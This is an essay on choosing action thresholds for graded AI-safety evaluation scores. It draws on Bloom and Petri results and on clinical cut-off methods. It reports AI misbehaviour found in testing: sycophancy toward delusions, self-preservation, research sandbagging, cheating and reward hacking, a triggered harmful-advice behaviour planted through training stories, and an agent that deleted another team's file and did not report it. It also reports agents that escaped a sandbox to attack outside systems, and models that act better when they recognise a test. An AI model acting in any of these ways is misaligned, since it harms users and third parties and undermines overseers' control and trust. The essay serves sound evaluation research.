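# When a Graded Score on a Concerning AI Trait Calls for Action

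## From a graded score to a decision

AI developers and outside evaluators test language models for traits that could cause trouble in use, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth), deception, resistance to shutdown, and doing more than the user asked for. They usually run the model through many artificial conversations and score each one for how strongly the trait appears. Ordinary models in everyday use tend to score somewhat above zero. The scores are graded, but the decisions that follow are mostly yes-or-no, such as whether to release a model or retrain it, so someone has to pick the score at which the response changes. Medicine and clinical psychology have long faced the same kind of choice, and most of the available methods come from those fields.

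Suppose a model is tested in 100 conversations with users who hold delusional beliefs, and the transcript of each conversation is scored out of 10 for sycophancy. Sixty transcripts score 1, 24 score 2, 10 score 3, and six score 8. In one of the six, the user believes he can talk to his cat by telepathy, and the model congratulates him and suggests exercises. Two reasonable engineers could accept all these scores and still disagree about what the developer should do. One looks at the average, 1.86, and concludes that the model behaves well, while the other reads the six transcripts and wants the release stopped.

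That case is hypothetical, but Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found the same pattern in three coding models tested for taking steps beyond the user's instructions. Across 900 test runs, the models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale of 1 to 10. About seven transcripts in ten scored 1, and a small cluster of higher scores pulled the averages up. Lim and Neo judged that the average run does not severely overstep the user's mandate. That seems right, but it leaves open what to do about the higher-scoring runs.

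### How evaluators make the scores

Bloom, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025, produces scores of this kind from little more than a written description of a behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages, with AI models doing the work in each:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description, plus any example transcripts, and writes out how the behaviour shows itself and why it matters.
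2. **Ideation.** A model invents test scenarios. Each one specifies a situation, a simulated user, the standing instructions for the model under test, and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and fakes the output of any software tools, while the model under test responds. For sycophancy towards delusions the conversation runs to five turns.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it contains. It can also score side qualities, such as whether the scenario was realistic and whether the tested model recognised the test (evaluation awareness).

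Another model, the meta-judge, then summarises the whole set. For their published comparison of 16 models, Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

Bloom condenses the scores in two main ways. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that reach a cut-off, which Gupta and colleagues set at 7 out of 10. The average score is the mean over all transcripts. The model in the opening case has an elicitation rate of 6% and an average of 1.86. A model with 86 transcripts at 2 and 14 at 1 has the same average but an elicitation rate of zero, so the average is a poor guide to rare, severe failures. The elicitation rate is a poor guide to mild flattery that turns up in every conversation. For example, a model with 94 transcripts at 6 and six at 8 also has a 6% elicitation rate, but its average is 6.12. Decision-makers would do well to ask for the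 full distribution.

Both figures depend on which scenarios went into the test as well as on the model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers an extreme example. Researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short stories, 1.7% of which featured a helpful character who gives subtly harmful advice after an insult, and then used Bloom to hold conversations with the trained model. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude and in none in which the user stayed polite. The measured rate would therefore be 8% in a test with equal numbers of rude and polite users, and 0% in a test with only polite users. Ordinary models' scores also depend on the scenario, though less strongly. In Lim and Neo's tests, a single model's average score differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring scenarios, while the gap between the best and worst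 models within any one scenario never exceeded 0.43.

Anthropic says the same about Petri, the older companion to Bloom. In Petri, a researcher writes instructions for a scenario, an auditor model acts it out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript on many traits. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for finding which behaviours exist and Bloom for measuring how common a known one is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with other models, because the absolute values depend on the "largely arbitrary" number of scenarios that could plausibly draw out the behaviour. In Anthropic's first Petri results, average sycophancy scores ranged from roughly 0.007 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. A policy limit of 0.05 based on those results could be stricter or looser on a different collection of scenarios. Anthropic has since handed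 Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, and the current version includes Bloom.

### One cut-off for the transcript, another for the model

Bloom's default of 7 out of 10 is a transcript cut-off, the score at which a single conversation counts as showing the behaviour. To decide what to do about the model, the developer also needs an action threshold, the overall result at which a stated response becomes obligatory. Bloom supplies no default for this. In the rule "Retrain if more than 5% of transcripts score 7 or higher", 7 is the transcript cut-off and 5% is the action threshold. People easily confuse the two because both are cut-offs on what looks like the same scale, and a sentence like "the threshold is 7" can leave the impression that someone has already decided what to do about the model.

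The appendix to Bloom's technical report shows how scores can be interpreted without leading to a decision. One test looked for research sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor work on AI safety research, in an ordinary Claude model. The behaviour appeared in 14% of scenarios. The meta-judge called the low rate "reassuring" and in the same sentence wrote that any sandbagging at all "warrants attention". Another test used a Claude model with secret instructions to stop voicing worries about AI safety whenever the user claimed to work at Anthropic. In that test, 60% of transcripts scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9, and the meta-judge wrote of "genuine alignment failures". Both comments are sensible, but without a threshold for action they don't settle what to do. The 14% rate can equally support releasing the model or investigating it.

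The transcript cut-off is itself less clear-cut than it looks. In the current version of Bloom, according to Meridian Labs' *Pipeline*, the judge model works from written descriptions of four bands of scores: 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. A team that kept the old cut-off of 7 with these instructions would split the third band, treating a 6 and a 7 as different in kind even though the judge has one description for both. Evaluators who run a scenario several times must also choose how to combine the scores, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* offers the mean, median, mode or maximum. Five runs that score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 8 have a mean of 2.6, a median of 1 and a maximum of 8, so only the maximum reaches the cut-off.

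Some evaluators ask the judge for a yes or no instead of a graded score. The judge in *Story Imprinting* classified each transcript as containing harmful advice or not. This design still has a cut-off, but it is in the wording of the judge's instructions, where a reader is less likely to notice it. Lim and Neo usefully combined the two approaches. Their yes-or-no judges also marked verdicts that were a tough call, and a separate judge scored how far the model went beyond its mandate and how serious the consequences were. A decision-maker cannot tell from a single trait score whether a model went far beyond its instructions without consequences that matter, or only slightly beyond them with consequences that do.

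### Counting right and wrong flags

Any cut-off will produce some errors, and medicine has standard names for them. Suppose careful human readers find real sycophancy in 20 of 200 transcripts, and a judge model scores the same 200 with a transcript cut-off of 7.

| | Readers find sycophancy | Readers find none | All transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 7 or higher | 16 true positives | 9 false positives | 25 |
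| Score of 6 or lower | 4 false negatives | 171 true negatives | 175 |
| All transcripts | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The base rate is how common the condition is among the things tested, here 20 of 200 transcripts, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the cut-off catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 171 of 180, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 16 of 25, or 64%. It is closer than sensitivity or specificity to what a developer with a flagged transcript wants to know, because those two are calculated from transcripts whose true status is already known. Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the test.

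Suppose lowering the cut-off to 5 catches 19 of the 20 true cases but also flags 36 of the 180 harmless transcripts. Sensitivity rises to 95%, specificity falls to 80%, and the positive predictive value drops to 35%, so about two in three flags are false alarms. With the same judge and transcripts, lowering the cut-off can only add flags, both correct and incorrect. Whether the three extra catches justify 27 extra false alarms depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

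The same terms apply to whole models. Sensitivity is the share of models with a real problem that the action threshold catches, and a false positive is a sound model that the developer retrains or withholds unnecessarily. Measuring either requires knowing which models really have the problem. People can at least debate whether one transcript is sycophantic, but nobody has an independent list of which released models are too sycophantic. Gupta and colleagues name this absence of ground truth as a key difficulty in reading Bloom's results. They partly addressed it by testing model organisms, which are models deliberately prompted or trained to show a known bad trait.

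A model may not show a trait even when it is deliberately prompted to. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) prompted a model to show certain traits and found that only 61% of the replies did. An evaluator who counted every prompted reply as a true case would mark the judge down for missing behaviour that never occurred. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as a case before they calculate sensitivity.

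### The clinician's version of the problem

Doctors constantly have to make yes-or-no decisions about things that vary by degree. Blood pressure is measured on a continuous scale, but doctors call it hypertension from a systolic reading of 140. Most psychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, also vary by degree, and the clinician must still decide whether to start treatment.

Psychiatry has the same two layers of cut-off. A diagnosis often requires a certain number of symptoms, and a complaint must be severe enough to count as a symptom. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria*, a study of survey responses, shows how much the severity cut-off affects the symptom count. With a strict cut-off for each symptom, 40.1% of respondents had no clinical symptoms and 25.9% had more than five. Loosening the cut-off by a single point changed those shares to 24.0%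 and 44.4%, using the same answers from the same people. The distribution of symptom counts also had no gap that would make a natural dividing line, since the share of people declined smoothly as the number of symptoms rose.

Harm may increase steadily with a score rather than set in at a definite point. The committee behind the fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual looked for such a point in a group of childhood behaviour disorders by plotting the number of symptoms against how impaired the children were. According to *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, those plots were almost always straight lines. With a straight line, each extra symptom goes with about as much extra impairment as the one before, so no number of symptoms stands out as the place to set a cutoff.

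Cut-offs on a continuous scale can still be useful. McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025) argue in *New diagnosis in psychiatry* that once clinicians stop treating a cut-off as a natural boundary, they can move it to suit the decision, setting it low for a cheap, safe intervention and higher for a risky one. In their view, its position should depend on evidence from outside the symptom scale, such as the side effects of the available treatments or the chance that the illness will progress. This approach carries over rather well to AI models. There is probably no answer to whether a model that scores 6% for sycophancy is sycophantic. There may be an answer to whether 6% justifies another week of testing, and it may differ from the answer to whether 6% justifies cancelling the release.

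*Strategies for Establishing Clinical-Decision Thresholds in Psychiatry*, a review in *JAMA Psychiatry* by Kotelnikova, Clark and colleagues (2026), is the fullest survey of ways to set a cut-off score. It reports that researchers commonly choose the score that best separates people who have a diagnosis from people who do not. That gives little help with other decisions, such as whom to include in a prevention programme or which of two treatments to offer. Using this method for an AI model would also require an agreed diagnosis, and the nearest substitute is a set of models that everyone accepts as good or bad.

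The review compares this practice with four strategies from psychiatry, psychology, internal medicine and health economics. The first, statistical deviance, compares a score with those of the general population and often yields several cutoffs (mild, moderate, severe); neuropsychologists and medical laboratories use it widely. The second, functional impairment, sets the cutoff where people start to have trouble managing their lives. The third uses the probability of a bad outcome, such as death, and is common in internal medicine but rare in psychiatry. The fourth weighs the costs and benefits of a particular action at each level of severity or risk, and is becoming more common in European psychiatry.

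The four strategies require different evidence to judge the model with six transcripts at 8. Statistical deviance requires scores from other models on the same test. Functional impairment requires evidence of how sycophantic answers affect the people who receive them. The third strategy requires a link between the test score and later incidents, and the fourth requires estimates of how bad both delay and harm would be. A developer could easily arrive at four different action thresholds. Kotelnikova and colleagues acknowledge that every strategy except statistical deviance involves value judgments, so the people affected should help set the threshold. They also stress that clinicians weigh all the information they have, and that a threshold is only one factor. They describe the four strategies as greatly underused in psychiatry and in urgent need of study, so AI evaluators who borrow them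 would be using methods that psychiatry has not yet tested thoroughly on patients.

### Where a model is unlike a patient

Patients usually arrive with a complaint, such as pain or being unable to work, and that distress is evidence about where the line should go. McGorry and colleagues argue that a flexible border between health and illness has the advantage of giving patients a say in when to seek help. Evaluators of a language model have no such complaint to start from, so they have to look for impairment in the model's effects on other people. With sycophancy, those people's reports may be unreliable, because a user whose delusion the model has just endorsed may be happy with the conversation.

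Testing a model, however, is far easier than testing a patient. A clinician gets an hour or so with a patient, who will remember the questions next time, whereas an evaluator can start a fresh copy of the model for every conversation. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran each model through 181 scenarios with two different auditor models and had three judge models score every transcript, which produced 1,086 scores per model. If six transcripts in a hundred look worrying, the developer can run another thousand. This removes one common reason for acting on thin evidence, but it doesn't correct errors that affect every conversation, such as when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Anthropic's attempts to make the scenarios more realistic cut signs of such recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%, so a good deal of it remained.

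The largest difference is probably scale. A wrong decision about a patient affects that patient and people close to them, whereas a released model talks to many people at once. Skapars and Manino (2026) point out in *BLOOM-WILT* that deployment puts a model through orders of magnitude more interactions than any test can, so ordinary users may routinely meet failures that evaluators saw rarely or never. If a model holds ten million conversations a day and goes badly wrong in one of every 100,000, it has 100 bad conversations a day because of a fault that a test of 100 transcripts would almost certainly miss.

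The 6% from the opening case does not translate as directly into the share of users affected. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington policy institute, tells policymakers that the most alarming results come from stress tests, in which researchers deliberately create conditions that encourage bad behavior. Six failures in 100 conversations with deluded users might mean a handful of failures in a million ordinary conversations, or many more, depending on who uses the model and for what. A doctor can treat only the patients who need it, but a developer who withdraws or retrains a model changes it for everyone, including users whose conversations would have scored 1.

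## Cut-offs based on how unusual a model is

The most direct way to judge a model's score is to compare it with ordinary models' scores on the same test, a strategy psychologists call statistical deviance. It appeals to developers because nobody has to agree in advance which models are bad or estimate how much harm a bad one does. But developers do need to know how ordinary models behave, and ordinary models vary widely on the traits that worry developers.

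### What ordinary models score

In December 2025 Anthropic published Bloom results for 16 models from six developers. The tests covered delusional sycophancy, self-preservation (resisting shutdown or replacement), self-preferential bias (a model favouring itself when it should judge neutrally) and instructed sabotage (secretly carrying out a harmful side task when ordered to). Gupta and colleagues designed the sabotage test to measure ability, since the model has no motive of its own, so a high score doesn't mean that the model would sabotage anything unprompted.

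For delusional sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.5 had an elicitation rate of 0%, Kimi K2 Thinking 2%, most GPT models between 9% and 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88%. Typical rates also varied by trait. Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 0% for sabotage and 10% for self-preservation, but 43% for self-preferential bias, where most GPT models scored 53% to 61%. If a developer applied a 20% limit to all four traits, Opus 4.5 would fail only on self-preferential bias, even though most GPT models had higher rates of it.

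Some traits that sound alarming are common. When Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on model organisms, an unmodified Claude model promoted itself in about 65% of transcripts, at least as often as the copy instructed to do so. In another comparison, an unmodified model rigged code to pass the known test cases in about 39% of transcripts.

More recent figures come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished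 without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, and the four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

A different setting can change these rates drastically. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams of agents, using six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An evaluator could take either figure as the ordinary rate, depending on whether they test agents alone or with others.

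Even the order of the models can depend on the test. The two Claude models tied on Gray Swan's benchmark, but on another benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in roughly 30%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls this second benchmark, which was run over a couple of days, very tentative. To call a model unusual, an evaluator therefore has to run the comparison models through the same scenarios under the same conditions, rather than use an average from someone else's test.

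### Looking for a natural break

The cut-off would be easy to place if models came in two types, sound and unsound, with few in between. Psychologists have long used a family of statistical tests, called taxometric analysis, to check whether people fall into distinct types. One of these tests uses two measures of the same condition, such as two depression questionnaires. The researcher ranks people by their score on the first questionnaire and tries a cut at many points in the ranking. For each cut, the researcher calculates how much higher the average score on the second questionnaire is for people above the cut than for people below it. If the sample contains two distinct groups, the difference is largest when the cut falls between them. If depression is a continuum, the difference is smallest near the middle of the ranking and grows toward both ends.

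Real curves are messy, so researchers now simulate two datasets that match the real one, one with two built-in groups and one that is continuous. They then calculate an index of which simulation's curve is closer to the real curve. A value of 0.5 means that both fit equally well, values above 0.55 favour categories, and values below 0.45 favour a continuum. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues pooled 317 such findings in *Dimensions over categories* and found an overall value of 0.40. Findings for a continuum outnumbered findings for categories by five to one. Mental disorders were not significantly more likely than normal personality differences to form categories, although autism, problem gambling, alcohol use disorder and three other conditions remained plausible candidates for categories.

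The way researchers gather a sample can make a continuous trait look like separate categories. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, reviewed 14 taxometric studies of childhood developmental conditions. ADHD and language impairment mostly looked continuous, while most autism studies reported a category, but many of those had recruited diagnosed and undiagnosed people separately and merged them. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated a purely continuous trait and sampled it that way, the tests consistently found a category. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by pooling released models with model organisms. The gap between the two groups would be real, but researchers would have created it by building the model organisms, so it would be little evidence of whether released models divide into types.

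These tests are not yet practical for released models alone because there are too few of them. Haslam and colleagues found a median sample of about 960 in the taxometric literature, while Gray Swan's benchmark has 20 models. There are enough transcripts, but a break among them would help to place only the transcript cut-off, not the action threshold. By eye, Gray Swan's published rates have no obvious gap between normal and abnormal, as the ranges for different developers overlap. This is weak evidence for a continuum, because measurement error can blur the boundary between two separate groups so that their scores form one smooth curve (Ruscio, 2019, *Normal Versus Pathological Mood*).

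Philosophers disagree about what follows if there is no break. Serpico and Petrolini's *Crossing the Threshold* sets out the main positions. Freud held that the line between normal and abnormal minds is only a convention. The psychologist Nick Haslam, lead author of the taxometric review, allows for a middle case in which people choose the line but have reasons for where they put it. For example, doctors can set the limit for high blood pressure roughly where the risk to health starts to rise faster. Serpico and Petrolini think that disorders differ in kind from health, and that smoothly varying symptoms don't count strongly against this. They argue that everyone has some level of skill at social communication, but that this doesn't make everyone slightly autistic. On their account, a disorder is a stable configuration of many traits and causes, and a single scale of severity can hide that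 configuration.

Their argument has some force for language models. The model in *Story Imprinting* gave harmful advice only to rude users. Averaged over all users, it would seem mildly harmful, but its training had given it something close to a switch. When a fault has a trigger like this, evaluators may find a real boundary by varying the conditions. Ordinary flattery shows no sign of having such a trigger, and until someone finds a break in the scale, I think developers should assume that they are choosing the cut-off rather than discovering it. Ruscio takes the same view of mood disorders and adds that such categories are worth keeping only if they prove more useful than the underlying scale.

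### From a raw score to a T-score

Clinicians can still measure how far someone is from the average without a natural break. The usual tool is the T-score, which puts every test on a common scale with an average of 50. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference group, such as adults of the same age or, for AI, recently released models of similar capability.
2. Give the whole group the same test, and calculate the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean.
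3. Convert the new score with the formula T = 50 + 10 × (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
4. Set the bands. Many clinical questionnaires treat 65 to 69 as borderline and 70 or above as clearly elevated.

A T-score of 65 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a T-score of 70 is 2 above. If scores are normally distributed, about 6.7% of the reference population scores above 65 and 2.3% above 70.

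Suppose ten released models have elicitation rates for sycophancy of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8%. The mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 1.83, so a T-score of 65 corresponds to a rate of 7.7% and a T-score of 70 to 8.7%. The model from the opening case had six bad transcripts in a hundred, which gives it a T-score of 55. That score is unremarkable, so it would not support the engineer who read those six transcripts and wanted the release stopped.

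When the group is small, one unusual model can shift the bands a lot. Suppose the evaluator adds an eleventh model with a rate of 63%, about as far from the rest as Gemini 3.8 Flash is from the best models on Gray Swan's benchmark. The mean rises to 10.3% and the standard deviation to 17.6 percentage points.

| New model's elicitation rate | T-score against the ten models | T-score with the eleventh added |
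|---|---|---|
| 6% | 55 | 48 |
| 8% | 66 | 49 |
| 9% | 72 | 49 |
| 40% | 242 | 67 |

One bad model has raised the rate needed for a T-score of 70 from 8.7% to 45%, so a model that flatters deluded users in 40% of conversations is now only borderline. The opposite problem arises when nearly every model scores zero. If nine reference models have a rate of 0% and the tenth has 1%, a new model with one bad transcript in a hundred gets a T-score of 78. Both problems are likely because trait scores for AI models often bunch at the bottom of the scale, with a few far above. For the same reason, the percentages from the normal distribution will often be wrong.

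Medical laboratories often use ranks instead. A typical reference range for a blood test covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people, so its upper limit is the 97.5th percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution. One healthy person in 40 will exceed that limit by definition. This matters little for a single test, but the false alarms add up when a patient has many tests.

False alarms would add up for AI models too, since evaluators usually score a model on many traits. Suppose an ordinary model is scored on 20 traits, each with a cut-off at the 97.5th percentile. If the traits are independent, the chance that it stays under all 20 cut-offs is 0.975^20, or about 0.60, so about 40% of ordinary models would exceed at least one. For the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker, the same calculation gives 35%.

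Stricter rules reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. With 20 traits, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 2.5% would mean moving each cut-off to about the 99.87th percentile, a T-score of 80. Many models with a real but moderate problem would then pass. Requiring two elevated traits before acting lowers the share of ordinary models flagged to about 9%, but misses a model with a single severe fault. Real traits are unlikely to be independent. If cheating and deception tend to occur together, fewer ordinary models will be flagged, and those that are will tend to have several flags at once.

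### A small and shifting reference group

A clinical test may have thousands of mostly unrelated people in its reference group, while an AI evaluator has perhaps 10 or 20 models. With ten reference models and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, the strictest rule is to flag a new model that scores worse than all of them. An eleventh model drawn from the same population has a one in 11 chance of being the worst by luck, so even this rule has a false alarm rate of 9%. Lowering the rate to 2.5% would require 39 reference models.

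Models from the same developer also share methods and often training data, so four of them provide less information than four unrelated models would. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation within a group. Twenty models, four from each of five developers, count as about eight independent ones if the correlation is 0.5. Some models from the same developer still differ widely. In Anthropic's Bloom results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a self-preservation rate of 87% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 7%.

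That pair also shows how quickly the average can change. Among Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 had self-preservation rates of 82% and 85%, while the later Opus 4.5 had 10%. A new model at 40% would look reassuring next to the older two but alarming next to Opus 4.5. Evaluators would have to recalculate the mean with every generation, and a model that passed at first could later fail without having changed.

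The choice of reference group can determine whether a model looks unusual. Ruscio describes how depression researchers often compare patients with "supernormal" volunteers, who are screened so carefully for any history of mental illness that they are quite unlike the general population. This makes the patients look more abnormal than they would in a comparison with ordinary people. According to Faisal, the seven lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's benchmark all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. If only those seven were the reference group, most of the other models would look abnormal, but if it included all 20 models, one that cheats in a tenth of its runs would look normal.

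### When the average model has the problem

The main weakness of this approach is that it measures how unusual a model is, not how harmful it is. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every frontier model the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. AISI counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of the task or takes an explicitly prohibited action, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. A model that cheats at the average rate on such a test has a T-score of 50. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack would have been just as harmful if the agents' tendency to cheat was statistically normal.

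Medicine has the same difficulty with mild, widespread conditions. Ruscio reports that people whose depressive symptoms fall short of a diagnosis outnumber people with the full disorder by so much that they account for more suicide attempts. Similarly, a model with an average sycophancy score and a hundred million users could do more damage than an extremely sycophantic model with few users.

A rare trait, on the other hand, may hardly matter. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on several quirks, including defending inanimate objects as though they had moral worth. The unmodified model almost never did this, while the copy instructed to do so did it in roughly 70% of transcripts. A released model with that habit would have an enormous T-score, even though the habit would do little more than puzzle its users. The developer should still investigate where the habit came from, since an unexpected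 trait may point to a mistake in training that had other effects. But the T-score alone would be a poor reason to withdraw the model.

### Comparison with a predecessor or a competitor

Developers can also use a single model as the reference group, usually their last release or a rival's current product. They then apply a rule such as "no worse than the previous version". This avoids estimating a standard deviation from a handful of models, and developers can use the comparison when deciding whether to replace the old model with the new one, a decision they face anyway.

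The standard objection to these cut-offs is that all models can get worse together. A developer who lets each release be two percentage points worse than the last, to allow for random variation, could go from 6% to 16% in five releases without breaking the rule. Comparison with competitors is no safer, because a developer whose model cheated in 45% of Gray Swan's runs could truthfully advertise that it cheats less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

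I think the objection shows that relative standards can't define acceptable behaviour, but they are still useful as warnings. For example, AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cyber evaluations before its release, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This is a change for the worse whatever the acceptable rate is, even if the older models already exceeded it. Developers can also limit the drift by keeping one old model as a permanent benchmark and rerunning it beside each new release, so that several small declines are measured as one large decline.

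Comparisons between models are also more stable than absolute rates when the test changes. Gupta and colleagues measured self-preferential bias in four Claude models under different set-ups and checked how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluator model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every set-up, but the other three models changed order, so a model's narrow lead over its predecessor may depend on the settings.

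A newer model may also be better at recognising tests. In one scenario, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, an improvement of 23 points. Adding one line that identified the scenario as part of a benchmark changed the rates to 53% and 7%, doubling the improvement to 46 points. If Fable 5.2 sometimes recognises a test without being told, comparing it with its predecessor will overstate how much its conduct has improved in ordinary use.

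A rule of "no worse than the previous version" can also mislead, because it would pass a successor that cheats as often as the old model but far more skilfully. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant, because a stronger model may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work.

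## Cut-offs based on known good and bad cases

Clinicians most often set a cut-off by checking scores against diagnoses, because a score can be unusual without being harmful. They give a questionnaire to people they have already assessed another way, usually by structured interview, and look for the score that best separates people with the disorder from people without it. AI evaluators have begun to do something similar with models they have deliberately made bad.

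### Picking the score

The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire with nine questions about the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27, and the usual cut-off for depression is 10. Cichoń, Kiejna and colleagues (2020), in *People with diabetes need a lower cut-off than others for depression screening*, gave it to 216 Polish patients with type 2 diabetes and interviewed them all. The interviews found major depression in 32 patients and none in the other 184. Cichoń and colleagues then worked out sensitivity and specificity at every possible score, including these five:

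| Cut-off | Depressed patients caught (of 32) | Others wrongly flagged (of 184) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 41 | 94% | 78% | 0.71 |
| 7 | 29 | 18 | 91% | 90% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 22 | 8 | 69% | 96% | 0.64 |
| 11 | 21 | 8 | 66% | 96% | 0.61 |
| 15 | 10 | 1 | 31% | 99% | 0.31 |

Researchers usually plot the full list as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Sensitivity is on the vertical axis, the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) is on the horizontal axis, and each cut-off is one point. A perfect cut-off would be in the top left corner, where the test catches every case and raises no false alarms. A worthless test produces a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disorder scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties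 counting as half. It is 0.5 for a worthless test and 1 for a perfect one, and the PHQ-9 reached 0.956 in this group. That is a very good result, but it describes the whole scale and doesn't help researchers choose a cut-off.

The most common way to choose a cut-off is to maximize Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On the graph, it is the height of the curve above the diagonal. At a cut-off of 10, the index is 0.6875 + 0.9565 − 1, or 0.64. At 11, it is 0.6563 + 0.9565 − 1, or 0.61. Moving from 10 to 11 misses one more depressed patient without reducing false alarms, so 11 is the worse choice in this group however one weighs the two errors. The index is highest at 7, which catches seven more depressed patients than the usual cut-off of 10 but wrongly flags ten more people.

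Whether that exchange is a good one depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Youden's index ignores this and weights sensitivity and specificity equally. Cichoń and colleagues recommend different cut-offs for different purposes, using the same data. For research, they recommend 7. For clinics, where an interview follows a positive result, they instead choose the cut-off with the highest sensitivity that keeps specificity at 75% or more, which is 5.

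### When the best score is an accident

Cichoń and colleagues also tested 99 people without diabetes, from a general hospital clinic and a psychiatric department. In this group, a cut-off of 11 did better than 10, with an index of 0.82 against 0.79. But both cut-offs identified all 23 depressed patients, and 11 did better only because it gave 14 false alarms instead of 16. In the diabetes group, 10 had done better than 11 because of a single patient. The best cut-offs for the two groups are further apart, at 7 for people with diabetes and 11 for people without, and Cichoń and colleagues conclude that people with diabetes need a lower cut-off. Two earlier studies they cite found the opposite, with best cut-offs of 12 and 13 for people with diabetes.

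Chance alone can produce disagreements of this size. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) showed this by resampling real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 PHQ-9 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as a complete population. In that population, a cut-off of 8 gave the highest Youden's index. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and found the best cut-off in each, as a researcher with only that sample would. These cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave 8. With samples of 1,000 people, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11, but only a third of the samples gave 8.

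The cut-offs also seemed more accurate than they were. The measured sensitivity at the chosen cut-off exceeded the sensitivity of the best cut-off in the full population by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100, 4.9 points in samples of 200 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Specificity was hardly affected because most participants weren't depressed. A sample of 100 contains only about ten depressed people, so each of them moves sensitivity by about ten points, and a researcher who picks the cut-off with the highest index tends to pick one that catches one or two more of them by chance. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 8 before drawing the samples, the average error stayed below one point at every sample size.

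Many published cut-offs come from samples small enough to have this problem. The 100 studies in the pool had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases. *Depression Screening and Patient Outcomes in Cancer*, a systematic review, found nine studies that looked for the best cut-off on one depression questionnaire. Each had between 14 and 40 cases, and the best cut-offs they found ranged from 5 to 11. Three other studies used a standard cut-off chosen in advance and reported sensitivities of only 7% to 50%. The obvious remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of cases and measure its accuracy on another. Levis and colleagues also want researchers to publish the results for every cut-off, so that readers can see whether the chosen one performed much better than those near it.

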